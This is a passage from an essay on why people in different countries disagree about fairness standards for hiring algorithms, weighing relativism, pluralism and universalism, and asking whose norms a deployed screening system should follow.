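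### Individualism and hierarchy

Culture is the most obvious alternative explanation. Rutar reports that moving from the most collectivist country to the most individualist is associated with a rise of about 40 percentage points in the share of meritocrats and a fall of about 30 points in the share of libertarians. Sambasivan and colleagues summarise decades of psychological research which found that people in the more collectivist and hierarchical societies of the East think about justice differently from people in the more individualist and egalitarian West, though most of that research took place in the United States and Western Europe.

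But individualist countries have much else in common. In *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the experiment, Ingvild Almås describes the countries with merit-based views as democratic, richer, more equal and more individualistic. With only 60 countries, researchers can't reliably separate these influences. Jordan and Egypt again don't fit the pattern, because neither is rich, yet people in both distinguished luck from performance more sharply than Americans did.

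Participants knew how the workers' pay had been determined, so culture can't have affected their choices just by changing their beliefs about this. Individualism is therefore mainly an explanation about values, though it could also work through willingness to act. Belguise and colleagues suggest that collectivist cultures place less emphasis on individual agency. If so, someone might think a pay gap is unfair but not see it as their place to change it.

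Participants from more unequal countries and regions also left more inequality in place in the experiment. Tungodden acknowledges that the researchers can't say whether the inequality or the acceptance of it comes first. People may get used to inequality, or they may vote for governments that tolerate it.

### Quotas and trust in institutions

People who have grown up with quotas might find it normal to correct for group differences. The best evidence comes from France, which has gender quotas and leans towards equal number, and from the Indian experts who wanted algorithms to respect reservations, India's quotas for disadvantaged groups. Japan is a counterexample.

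The 60-country experiment gives this explanation little support. India and South Africa both have extensive policies to make up for inherited disadvantage, but people there were unusually willing to leave inequality caused by luck in place, ranking 58th and 50th for the amount they left. The comparison is imperfect, since somebody can support quotas for Dalits because of centuries of oppression and not care who wins a lottery. Quotas may also produce both support and resentment. Even a clear link between quotas and opinions wouldn't show whether quotas had changed values or beliefs, because working alongside people hired under a quota could change what somebody thinks is fair or what they think those people can do. A better test would compare the same people's answers before and after a quota took effect.

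Trust in institutions could matter for a more practical reason, which is that people who expect employers to cheat when deciding who is qualified might prefer equal number because it requires only counting. French respondents fit this explanation, as they were also the least positive in the EU about software selecting applicants. But France is only one country, and the Eurobarometer question wasn't about employers' honesty.

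If trust explained the disagreement, French and American respondents could have identical values and differ only in how they think employers behave. The money experiment partly rules this out, because large differences remained even though participants didn't have to rely on an employer or a government. But participants did have to believe the researchers. Someone who doubted that the better-paid worker had really been more productive might well have split the money equally, and the formulas would have counted them as egalitarian.

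### Beliefs about discrimination

Beliefs about why people succeed are linked to opinions on policy. After making their choice, participants in the 60-country experiment rated statements, including one that the rich have had more luck than the poor. Those who put inequality down to luck or family background wanted more redistribution, and those who put it down to hard work wanted less. Globally, people thought luck played a bigger role than merit.

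In the draft results, these beliefs were uncorrelated with people's choices about the workers, so researchers can't infer someone's values from their beliefs and have to measure both. Between countries, though, differences in values and beliefs tend to shift support for redistribution in the same direction. People in richer countries were less accepting of luck and also more inclined to think that background explains who is rich. A poll on redistribution alone couldn't separate the two. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises a related point that Cappelen and Tungodden made in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, that people may agree that effort should determine income and still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept.

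None of the belief statements mentioned discrimination, though one about family opportunities came closest. The Ipsos poll suggests that beliefs about discrimination differ widely, since Chinese respondents were far more likely than American ones to trust people not to discriminate. If such beliefs determined which fairness measure people choose, Americans should favor correcting for base rates more than Chinese people do. The four-country survey shows no sign of that, but it didn't ask respondents why they thought the men in its hiring scenario had sold more.

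A factorial survey could test this explanation by giving all respondents the same reason for the men's higher sales. If the differences between countries then disappeared, they would have come from different beliefs about that reason. Nobody has tried this for hiring in several countries.

### Children and schooling

Some differences appear early in life. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a study by Blake and colleagues of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Children in all seven societies came to dislike getting less than another child. Dislike of getting *more* than another child was more common in the West.

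The shared result is perhaps more important, because it suggests that people everywhere object to unfairness when it disadvantages them. The difference in how people respond when they benefit from unfairness rests on few societies, since only Canada and the United States are Western. The children also had something to gain, unlike the adults who divided money between strangers, so a child who kept the larger share may have known it was unfair and wanted it anyway. The children could see who was getting what, so disagreement about the facts is an unlikely explanation, but ideas of fairness are hard to separate from self-interest in this study.

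Adults may pass their views about fairness on to children. Urban (2025) reports in *Fair or Unfair?* that researchers asked more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway to divide money between two children who had completed the same task. In Norway, 62% split the money equally, compared with 19% in Shanghai. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and whether participants were parents.

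People in Shanghai also agreed more strongly that children should learn that life isn't always fair, and in both places those who agreed more strongly accepted more inequality. This makes it harder to separate values from beliefs. Someone who leaves a five-year-old with nothing may think the outcome is fair, or may think it unfair but believe the lesson will be good for the child.

In Norway, most fifth-graders are egalitarian, but from seventh grade onwards most pupils are meritocrats. Almås and colleagues point out that brain development, culture or the experience of school could each explain this change. Norwegian 15-year-olds whose parents had little education and low incomes were more likely to be egalitarian than other pupils.

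Only experiments that randomly assign children or young people to different experiences can show that those experiences change their views. In an American experiment with three- and four-year-olds, those who attended a full-time pre-school were more egalitarian than a control group over two years after the programme ended. By contrast, an education programme for young women in Kenya provided some evidence that higher academic achievement led to more meritocratic views. More schooling therefore doesn't push people towards one view of fairness, and the kind of schooling, or the age at which they get it, may matter more than the amount.

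## Does the disagreement show that there is no single correct standard?

The surveys don't establish moral relativism, the view that what is right depends on a society's norms and that no standard is correct everywhere. French respondents leaned towards equal number and American respondents towards equal opportunity, and a relativist could say that each standard is fair in the country where people leaned towards it. The relativist argument depends on disagreement that would remain if everybody had the same facts and made no mistakes, and nobody has shown that the disagreement about hiring algorithms is of that kind. Even if it is, there are explanations other than relativism.

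### The argument from disagreement

A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out a well-known argument from disagreement in three steps. This version applies it to hiring and adds steps 2 and 5:

1. People in different countries disagree about which fairness standard is right.
2. Some of this disagreement is fundamental, meaning that it would remain if everybody knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and set self-interest aside.
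3. The best explanation of fundamental disagreement is that no single standard is correct.
4. So there is probably no single correct standard.
5. So the correct standard for each country is the one that its own norms support.

Disagreement about fairness in hiring doesn't by itself show that there is no single correct standard. According to Oxford University Press's summary, the philosopher James Rachels criticised cultural relativism for this kind of inference, because a premise about what people believe can't prove a conclusion about what is true. If doctors in two countries disagree about whether a drug works, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether it works.

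The argument in the handout comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing. He thought that people's different ways of life explain moral disagreement better than the idea that some cultures have poorer access to moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory* gives his example of two cultures with different views on monogamy. Mackie thought that people mostly approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. The equivalent claim about hiring would be that French people favour equal number because they are used to gender quotas.

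Mackie, though, stopped at step 4 and concluded that all claims about objective right and wrong are false. He wasn't a relativist, because on his view neither the French nor the American answer is correct, even locally. A relativist therefore needs a further argument to reach step 5.

Agreement wouldn't have settled the matter either. Mackie points out in *Inventing Right and Wrong* that everybody could value the same thing without it being objectively valuable, so even if all four countries had chosen equal opportunity, that wouldn't have proved it correct.

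### How deep the disagreement goes

Relativists usually start from the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026). The surveys on fairness measures don't establish this, because much of the disagreement they found was between people in the same country. If disagreement is a reason to think fairness varies by country, it seems just as good a reason to think fairness varies by person, which few relativists want to say.

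People also agree about fairness at a more abstract level. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided justice into a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying standard for deciding which cases are alike. The paper suggests that French and American respondents could accept the constant part and still disagree about how to apply it.

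Some apparent disagreement could come from translation. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can disagree about something only if they agree about a lot else. If another society seemed to have mostly false beliefs about trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated its word for "tree". Survey researchers discuss the same problem under the name "measurement equivalence". The odder a country's answers look, the more reason they have to check the questionnaire. One reply to Davidson is that moral words may be more like "amusing" than "tree", and people really do differ a lot in what they find amusing.

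Step 2 is harder to establish than step 1. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Gilbert Harman, one of the best-known defenders of relativism, sets a demanding test for the claim that conflicting moral judgments can both be right: neither judgment can rest on a factual mistake, a failure to appreciate the facts or bad reasoning. Sasaki and colleagues' survey can't show that the judgments it collected pass this test, because most respondents failed the comprehension questions and nobody asked the rest why they thought the men had sold more.

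Self-interest is a less likely explanation for the survey results. Women were a minority of the applicants in the hiring scenario, so selecting equal numbers of men and women would have helped them. If self-interest had driven the answers, women should have chosen that option more often than men, but there was no sign that they did.

Societies can also share a value but need different rules because their conditions differ. David Wong, another relativist, discusses this possibility in *Descriptive relativism* (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. He gives the relativist reply that different conditions can't explain every case, such as disagreement about whether eating animals is right. Harman uses a similar example. Typical middle-class Americans accept that they shouldn't make animals suffer needlessly, while typical Hopi people, according to a study from the 1950s, didn't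 accept such a strong demand. Harman thinks that neither ignorance nor irrationality explains the difference.

The nearest equivalent for fairness is the 60-country experiment on dividing money, in which people disagreed even though they had the same facts about the two workers. This makes it plausible that some disagreement about hiring is fundamental, but much of it could still be factual.

### Recorded qualifications and real ability

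Choosing a fairness measure often involves a factual assumption that people can't easily check. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the attributes an employer wants to know about (the "construct space") from those it can observe (the "observed space"). For example, an employer might want to know how well applicants understand a job but have to rely on their years of experience.

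They describe two assumptions about how these are related. "What you see is what you get" means that observed differences between applicants closely match the real ones. "We're all equal" means that the groups have essentially the same real abilities, so a large observed gap must come from somewhere else, such as biased measurement. For the hiring example, write $b$ for a group's recorded base rate and $q$ for the share of its applicants who really are qualified. In simplified form, the assumptions are

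$$\text{what you see is what you get: } q_m = b_m \text{ and } q_w = b_w$$

$$\text{we're all equal: } q_m = q_w$$

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses similarly exact versions. It explains that some such assumption is hard to avoid because the real attribute usually can't be measured, so nobody can check directly whether the groups are equal.

In the example of 200 men and 100 women, giving all qualified applicants the same chance meant selecting 50 men and 10 women, assuming the records were right. If men and women are equally likely to be qualified, and the records are right about the men, then the records have missed 30 qualified women. There are then 150 qualified applicants for 60 places, so each should have a 40% chance, and the employer should select 40 men and 20 women, which is demographic parity. Two people can therefore agree that qualified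 applicants deserve equal chances and still choose different measures because they disagree about whether the records are accurate.

Friedler and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. If the groups really are equal, a procedure that gives them similar outcomes is non-discriminatory. If they aren't, the same procedure can discriminate against the group with more ability. When observations are accurate, an employer can treat people with similar abilities similarly by treating similar-looking applicants similarly. (A yes-or-no decision can't do this perfectly, because two nearly identical applicants may fall on either side of the cut-off.)

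Both assumptions can also be false at once. Managers might underrate women in a country where there is also a smaller real gap, perhaps because fewer women have had the relevant training.

The disagreement still isn't only about facts, because "we're all equal" has a second reading. Someone might accept that the groups differ in ability but think the employer should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside applicants' control, such as the quality of their local school. The mathematics is the same under both readings, so a survey respondent's choice of demographic parity alone doesn't show whether they distrust the records or are expressing a view about justice.

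Friedler and colleagues also draw on the economist John Roemer, who suggested that people may disagree about *when* in life to level the playing field. Two people could agree completely about the effects of bad schools, but one might want employers to correct for them while the other thinks correction should end at school.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that people who seem to disagree about whether to be fair to individuals or to groups are often really disagreeing about how much structural discrimination exists.

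### Relativism, pluralism and universalism

Universalists think that the same basic moral principles apply everywhere, but they can accept different rules in different places. In Harman's example, people ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France because one principle requires everyone to follow local law and custom. Similarly, a single correct principle can require different fairness measures in two countries because their circumstances differ.

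Relativists think that the principle itself can differ. The correct measures are then $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$, which may differ even in identical circumstances. In Harman's more careful definition, one person can be subject to a moral demand that doesn't apply to another, without a more basic moral demand on both of them that explains the difference.

Pluralists think that several values are real, such as rewarding merit and sharing jobs between groups, and that people may reasonably rank them differently. Isaiah Berlin held that objective values like liberty and equality can conflict without any common scale for comparing them, and he rejected the label "relativism". For a pluralist, the correct standard may be a set of acceptable measures instead of a single one. *Moral Ambivalence, Relativism, and Pluralism* (2016) distinguishes pluralism from relativism by arguing that a pluralist can think,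 from a single point of view, that two incompatible actions are both permissible.

Some views combine these elements. Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues for a "bounded plurality" of true moralities. Human nature and the need for cooperation rule some moralities out, and a society's own norms choose among the rest. If $U(x)$ is the set of measures that pass the universal test, the correct measure for country $c$ satisfies

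$$f_c(x) \in U(x)$$

For example, Wong thinks that every adequate morality needs some norm of returning good for good, according to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. That norm probably rules out a system that never hires members of a low caste, however qualified they are, since it would take their cooperation and give them little back. It doesn't obviously rule out any of the four fairness measures.

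### Two countries and the same job

Suppose that two countries, A and B, each have 60 sales jobs to fill from the same mix of applicants as in the earlier example. Most people in A choose demographic parity, and most people in B choose equal opportunity. Whether relativism matters here depends on why they differ:

| What differs | Universalist | Pluralist | Relativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of exclusion | Both can be right | Both can be right | Both can be right |
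| Beliefs about why base rates differ | At least one country has its facts wrong | At least one country has its facts wrong | At least one country has its facts wrong |
| Only values | One is wrong, unless the correct principle permits both | Either measure may be acceptable in either country | Each measure can be right in its own country |

For the first row, suppose A barred women from sales work until recently, while B never did. A universalist could say that employers everywhere should help make up for past exclusion from their trade. This principle supports demographic parity in A but not in B. Harman would agree that this isn't relativism, because the two countries' different situations explain why the principle supports parity in only one of them. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people in B what they would want if their country had A's history.

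In the second row, the countries have the same history and equally good records, but people in A think that managers have underrated women and people in B don't. A trial in which applicants do the actual job and someone who doesn't know their gender assesses the results could help show who is right. Harman, a relativist, thinks that a moral demand can apply to people who reject it, if they reject it only because they don't know the facts or have reasoned badly. If the records in B really miss qualified women, and people there would switch to demographic parity on learning this, a relativist can say that equal opportunity was the wrong choice for B all along.

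The theories disagree only in the last row, where people in A simply care more about sharing jobs between groups and people in B care more about individual merit. Suppose an employer in A uses equal opportunity anyway. A relativist could say the employer is acting wrongly because it is in A, while a pluralist could say it is doing nothing wrong. A universalist would first ask which measure is actually fair.

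The differences between countries are probably a mixture of the kinds in all three rows. Nobody has measured the proportions, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is relevant to the argument for relativism.

### If only values differ

Relativism, pluralism, and a hard-to-correct moral mistake by one side can each explain why the well-informed people in the last row disagree. Relativists find it implausible that one society is simply worse than another at seeing moral truth. Their opponents reply that philosophers also disagree about relativism, with little prospect of agreement, so by the same reasoning there would be no objective truth about relativism. A relativist can accept this or argue that debates about the nature of morality are easier to resolve than moral debates. The second answer seems optimistic, because philosophers have debated the nature of morality for so long.

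Step 5 raises the problem of which society counts. An Indian job applicant may be a Dalit, a Christian, a Tamil and an engineer, and these groups may have different norms about hiring. If the national majority's norms decide what is fair, a Dalit who objects to them is wrong by definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial solution, in which what is right depends on a society's fundamental standards rather than on what its members currently think. Campaigners against slavery could then have been right by American standards before most Americans agreed with them. But this makes polls less useful, because a society's members can be mistaken about what its standards imply. A few hundred French people's answers to an unfamiliar questionnaire are weak evidence of what France's fundamental standards require.

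### From a survey result to a duty

Even if a perfect survey found that 70% of people in a country consider demographic parity the fairest measure, it wouldn't follow that employers there ought to use it. That would require another premise, for example that employers ought to use whichever measure most people consider fair. This is a moral claim that a survey can't establish, since asking people whether they accept it would only show how many do. In *Beyond Fairness*, Wenzel, Kaufman and Dabbish (2023) similarly distinguish between describing people's moral judgments and deciding what people should do. They warn that designers who go too far in appealing to users' moral biases can cause harm.

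Popular opinion can still be evidence. Suppose that one of two measures is correct and that each respondent independently has a 51% chance of choosing it. If both measures seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand, and one gets 20 more votes than the other, the odds in its favour are

$$\left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right)^{20} \approx 2.2$$

These odds assume that people formed their opinions independently. If the extra 20 people all got their opinion from the same school textbook, they provide about as much evidence as one person, and the odds fall to about 1.04. If respondents share a prejudice that makes them wrong more often than right, a larger majority is evidence against the majority view.

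People may judge local facts more reliably than abstract questions of fairness. Women who have worked in a country's sales firms might know that managers give men the best customers, and prefer demographic parity for that reason. An outside developer who has only the sales figures has reason to find out why they prefer it before overruling them.

Employers can also have a reason to follow a widely accepted standard even if it isn't the best one available. Applicants may have planned around it, and once an employer has announced a rule, people can legitimately expect the employer to apply it consistently. These reasons have limits. If most people in a country thought employers should reject married women, applicants' familiarity with the practice wouldn't make it fair.

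### "Follow local norms" as a universal rule

A software company that tried to avoid these arguments by adopting whatever standard is normal in each country would still need some reason to think that "follow local norms" is the correct rule for every country. Harman makes the same point about the principle that people should do what their own society's morality requires. He doubts that it is even a version of relativism, because it looks like a moral principle that applies to everyone.

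Relativism also does not imply that companies should tolerate other countries' standards. If moral truth varies by society, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some societies and false in others. A relativist could not say that a company was mistaken to export its own standards if its society's norms required it to.

Harman has a good answer to the objection that relativism implicitly depends on a universal moral principle. According to the objection, if a demand applies to one person and not to another, a more basic principle that covers both must explain why. Harman agrees that there must be an explanation but denies that it has to be a moral one. A French employer might be bound by equal number because its existing values make it rational to accept that demand, while an American employer with different values might have no such reason. The only demand on both is to be rational,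 which isn't a moral demand.

This makes relativism coherent, but it doesn't give the software company the rule it wanted. Under Harman's theory, moral demands depend on what the person making the choice accepts, or would accept if better informed, not on where the customers live. An American developer who doesn't share French values may have no moral duty to follow them. French law would still apply because, as Harman points out, legal demands bind people in an area whether or not they have a compelling reason to obey.

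Many people will also find one consequence of the theory hard to accept. Harman thinks that some professional criminals may not be subject to the moral demand not to kill, because they don't accept it and aren't ignorant or irrational. By the same reasoning, an employer who sincerely sees nothing wrong with rejecting women could also not be subject to the demand not to discriminate.

Wong offers relativists a better reason to respect local standards. In earlier work, he proposed that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If the United States and France differ only in values, an American company that imposes equal opportunity on the French may be unable to give them a reason they should accept. But Wong took this principle from Kant, who wasn't a relativist, and a society that rejected it would have no reason to act on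 it.

Wong's later work relies more openly on a universal claim. He argues that any adequate morality will value peaceful and non-coercive relations with people who disagree, because serious disagreement is inevitable and every morality has to make cooperation possible. This is a reasonable defence of giving weight to local norms, and universalists can accept it too. The argument also applies within a country, so a company that follows the majority's standard in India should be able to justify it to the Dalit applicants its software rejects.

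## Whose fairness norms should a deployed system follow?

Someone has to choose the fairness standard that a hiring algorithm follows, and knowing which standard is right doesn't by itself give anyone the right to choose, just as working out the ideal tax rate doesn't give an economist the authority to tax people. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that someone who discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else of it, so building it into powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. The question of who has the authority to choose would therefore remain even if one standard were correct everywhere.

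The six main candidates for what a system should follow are the norms of the country where the job is, the norms of the company's home country, universal human rights, a universal minimum with local freedom above it, principles that people with different moral views could all accept, and the result of a fair public procedure. These standards conflict most clearly when most people in a country accept software that harms a minority living there.

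### A screener that most people accept

In a hypothetical country, a tenth of the population belongs to a minority with its own first language. An employer there has 100 office jobs and 1,000 applicants, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, and 40% of each group is qualified. Its screening software gives extra points to native speakers of the majority's language, although every qualified applicant speaks it well enough for the job. National law doesn't mention language, and 80% of adults tell a pollster that the software is acceptable. The employer belongs to a foreign company, which bought the software from a developer in a third country.

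| | Qualified majority applicants selected | Qualified minority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| With the language points | 96 of 360 (26.7%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Without them | 90 of 360 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Because the base rates are equal, the second row does better on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Equal number would require even more minority hires. So nobody can use any of the four measures to defend the screener.

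The language points raise a qualified majority applicant's chances by less than two percentage points and lower a qualified minority applicant's by 15. The majority is nine times as large, so each of its members gains a ninth of what each minority member loses. People could easily accept a rule like this without noticing these effects.

### Local norms and home norms

The best argument for following the norms of the country where the job is located is self-government. People there live with the results, and they can change a local standard through local politics. Gabriel finds this appealing because people then live under principles they have endorsed themselves, provided those principles have the right kind of support.

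But whether the screener passes depends on what "local norms" means. It passes if the norms are whatever most people accept or whatever the law says. It might fail if they are the principles behind the law, since the same country's constitution may promise equal treatment to everyone.

Law has some advantages over opinion polls because it is public and people can challenge it in court. Boeglin (2026) defends a "law-first approach" to the wider problem of aligning AI with human values in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. However, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Pak-Hang Wong (not the relativist David Wong) points out that laws change slowly and that algorithms can disadvantage groups that no law lists. The language points rely on such a gap in the law.

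Gabriel also gives three reasons to look beyond domestic principles. First, some popular practices are oppressive, and designers may need to rule them out. Second, even decent societies come into conflict when each follows its own ideas of right and wrong. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions, much as the internet's basic design has survived governments' attempts to localise it. The first reason is the one that matters for the screener. The third is weaker for hiring because an employer can change a cut-off or delete a criterion for one country.

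Companies could instead apply the standards they use at home. In *Values in Tension*, an article on the ethics of working abroad, Donaldson (1996) calls this the "absolutist" approach and places the right answer somewhere between it and following local norms. The absolutist has a good argument about responsibility, though. If a developer would refuse to sell the screener at home because it treats people unjustly, selling it abroad doesn't make the treatment any more just.

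Following the norms of the employer's or developer's home country makes the minority's prospects depend on where a company is registered. The employer's parent company might come from a country that bans language discrimination and the developer from one that doesn't, and the applicants have no say in the politics of either country. A developer used to French restrictions on ethnic data might never collect the figures that would reveal discrimination.

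A developer's nationality may not predict the values in its software. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that Chinese language models tend to reinforce American values when answering two well-known questionnaires on morals and values, even though the Chinese government has told developers to follow "socialist core values". The study suggests that English-language training data and American training methods could be responsible. These answers may not show how a model would rank CVs, but a developer who never chooses a fairness standard could easily export another culture's standard without intending to.

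### Human rights

In *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?*, Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz (2022) judge hiring algorithms by human rights because countries around the world accept these rights as limits on what companies may do. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights as well as obey the law, so being legal would not be enough to justify a hiring algorithm.

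They derive five requirements. A tool must make valid predictions, leave people enough control, avoid discrimination, protect privacy and be reasonably transparent. They conclude that hiring algorithms don't inherently violate these requirements but can violate them in use, and that companies carry the burden of proving that their tools don't discriminate.

Their definition of nondiscrimination is that people with the same properties have the same likelihood of an outcome, whatever their ethnicity, gender or similar attributes. In the notation used for the fairness measures, with $x$ for an applicant's properties and groups $M$ (majority) and $N$ (minority), this is

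$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, A=M) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, A=N)$$

If $x$ is only "qualified", the screener fails because 26.7% does not equal 10%. But if $x$ also includes the applicant's first language, the screener passes because it treats applicants with the same qualifications and first language alike. The formula doesn't specify which properties belong in $x$.

Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz fill this gap by saying that applicants have a right not to be rejected for characteristics unrelated to the work. But somebody has to decide which characteristics are related, and the majority might sincerely believe that sharing a first language is one of them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this is a general problem for AI alignment, because applying a principle takes judgment that the principle doesn't supply. Evidence could largely settle the language question, since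 the majority's belief is false if employees who speak the language as their second perform just as well. Criteria such as "fits the team" are harder to assess, because they can be accurate predictions precisely because colleagues are prejudiced.

Human rights are also less useful for choosing a fairness measure than for condemning the screener. Gabriel describes a trade-off between rights against harm, which have wide support but settle few questions, and rights to goods and services, which give more guidance but have less support. Bambauer and Zarsky similarly argue in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI-governance frameworks and ethical guidelines give little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness.

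### A universal minimum with local freedom

Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed integrative social contracts theory to give companies both universal limits and room for local differences. They imagine a contract among everyone who takes part in economic life. The parties would let each community make its own rules within a "moral free space" limited by hypernorms, which are basic principles that apply in every culture. As Freeman and Harris (2009) explain, the theory is meant to avoid relativism while letting communities shape what counts as acceptable behaviour.

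A local norm binds a company only if it is authentic and compatible with every hypernorm. A norm is authentic when most members of the community follow it and members have both a right to object (voice) and a right to leave (exit). For hiring, this could allow a company to use equal number in France and equal opportunity in the United States, as long as no hypernorm favours either measure.

The screener could fail both tests. The minority may have had no voice in choosing it, and leaving the country is a lot to ask of a job applicant. A norm against discrimination is also a plausible hypernorm.

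Donaldson and Dunfee suggest identifying hypernorms by looking for a convergence of religious, philosophical and cultural beliefs. By that test, every country whose people accept discrimination weakens the evidence for a hypernorm against it, so the minimum standard is least secure where minorities need it most. One reply is that people who accept the screener may still agree that no one should be denied a job because of irrelevant traits. They would then share the principle but disagree about which traits are relevant.

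Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo object to the imaginary contract itself, because they think a thought experiment is no substitute for discussion with the people a company affects. Scholz, Smith and de los Reyes revise the theory to meet this objection in *The enduring potential of justified hypernorms*. In their version, a manager looks to universal norms that came out of real discussion and that the company has signed up to. These norms can rule conduct out, but complying with them doesn't by itself make conduct legitimate, so a company still has to talk to people locally about everything above the minimum. This is a sensible change, though it only protects the minority if the company has signed up to a suitable norm.

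Recent work on AI proposes similar minimums with different contents. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests anchoring AI to values that recur across many cultures, including safety, relationships, the exercise of agency and membership of a moral community. It accepts that designers must make a moral choice when values are fundamentally opposed. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, checks majority opinion against accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness. The screener could meet all four conditions, because it breaks no law, the employer could describe it honestly, and everyone it selects can do the job. A minimum without an explicit rule against discrimination might therefore fail to protect the minority.

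### Principles that everyone could accept

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people with different religions and moral views could agree on principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel applies the idea to AI and considers human rights the most promising candidate for a global consensus, since people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

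Agreement on the word "fairness" does not settle which norms a system should follow. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues, which found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness". The documents differed on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. People who all endorse "fairness" may still disagree about whether it covers only the hiring process or also who gets the jobs.

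Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. It might seem obvious that nobody behind the veil would accept the screener. But a qualified applicant who has a 90% chance of belonging to the majority and a 10% chance of belonging to the minority would have an overall chance of selection of

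$$0.9 \times 26.7\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 25\%$$

The average chance of getting a job is the same with or without the language points, because the screener only redistributes the same 100 jobs. Someone who cared only about that average would be indifferent. People behind the veil would reject the screener only if they also cared about how badly they could do, as Rawls believed they would. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain and those who lose from AI.

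The veil of ignorance is less useful for choosing between fairness measures when base rates differ between groups. That choice is difficult because people disagree about luck and merit. The veil removes the disagreement by hiding people's moral beliefs, but it isn't clear what they would base the choice on instead.

More recent versions put more weight on how people reach an agreement. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that it isn't enough for AI to follow its users' intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither aim adequately addresses the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They think AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, and that these principles can vary with context. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, similarly suggest that impartial deliberation could identify suitable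 principles.

### A fair public procedure

Pak-Hang Wong's proposal is a procedure of this kind, designed for choosing a fairness measure. It adapts a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare, where no budget can cover every reasonable claim and people disagree about which claims should come first. Choosing between incompatible fairness measures is a similar problem. The procedure has four conditions:

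- **Publicity:** the decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons, including who gains and who loses, in language that ordinary people can understand.
- **Acceptability:** they look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the choice, and new evidence can change it.
- **Regulation:** a public body makes sure that companies meet the other three conditions.

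The second condition comes from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, who proposed it to replace a vaguer one about "relevant" reasons. It leads decision-makers to the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. One simple way to apply it is to calculate how much each person loses under each option compared with their best alternative, then choose the option with the smallest maximum loss. The largest loss is 15 percentage points with the language points and 1.7 without them. The procedure therefore rejects the screener, and an appeal to the overall efficiency of the economy wouldn't be enough to change that result.

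The case looks less clear if we count jobs instead of chances. Removing the language points moves six jobs from majority applicants to minority applicants, and each of those 12 people has a whole job at stake. But the majority applicants would have won theirs for an irrelevant reason. Pak-Hang Wong acknowledges that the acceptability condition can't settle competing claims by itself, so the procedure also needs some view about which reasons count.

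The procedure has limits in situations where minorities may need it. Pak-Hang Wong assumes a liberal democracy and that the interests people bring to the discussion are morally justifiable, which excludes plain prejudice before the discussion starts. Wong also does not specify whether non-citizens take part. If the minority in the example consists mostly of migrant workers, whether the procedure helps them could depend on the answer.

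None of the six answers works alone. The universal minimum with local freedom seems the best starting point, because it can forbid the screener without forcing one fairness measure on every country. But its minimum has to include nondiscrimination, and communities need something like Pak-Hang Wong's procedure to make choices beyond it.

### Majorities and adapted preferences

A national majority can't consent on a minority's behalf, and a national poll can hide the fact that the minority objects. If a minority makes up a share $m$ of the population, then

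$$\text{national approval} = (1-m)\,a_M + m\,a_N$$

where $a_M$ and $a_N$ are the approval rates in the majority and the minority. With a minority of 10%, approval could reach 90% without a single minority member agreeing. The 80% in the example could mean that 88% of the majority and 8% of the minority approve.

Defenders of local norms can reply that pollsters should report each group's answers separately, and that a country's norms include its protections for minorities. Both replies are reasonable, but defenders who make them give up the idea that whatever most people accept is fair. They also have to decide which minorities to count, since a survey that separates language groups may still hide the views of women within the smaller one.

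This can happen without any hostility from the majority. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that descriptions of a good employee are never neutral, because they include judgments about values, temperament and social behaviour. Majority members have always satisfied the preference for people who express themselves "naturally", so they may see it as a test of merit.

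The screener may be unfair even if the minority also accepts it. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less. Software that learns from such people's preferences could then reproduce the discrimination that shaped those preferences.

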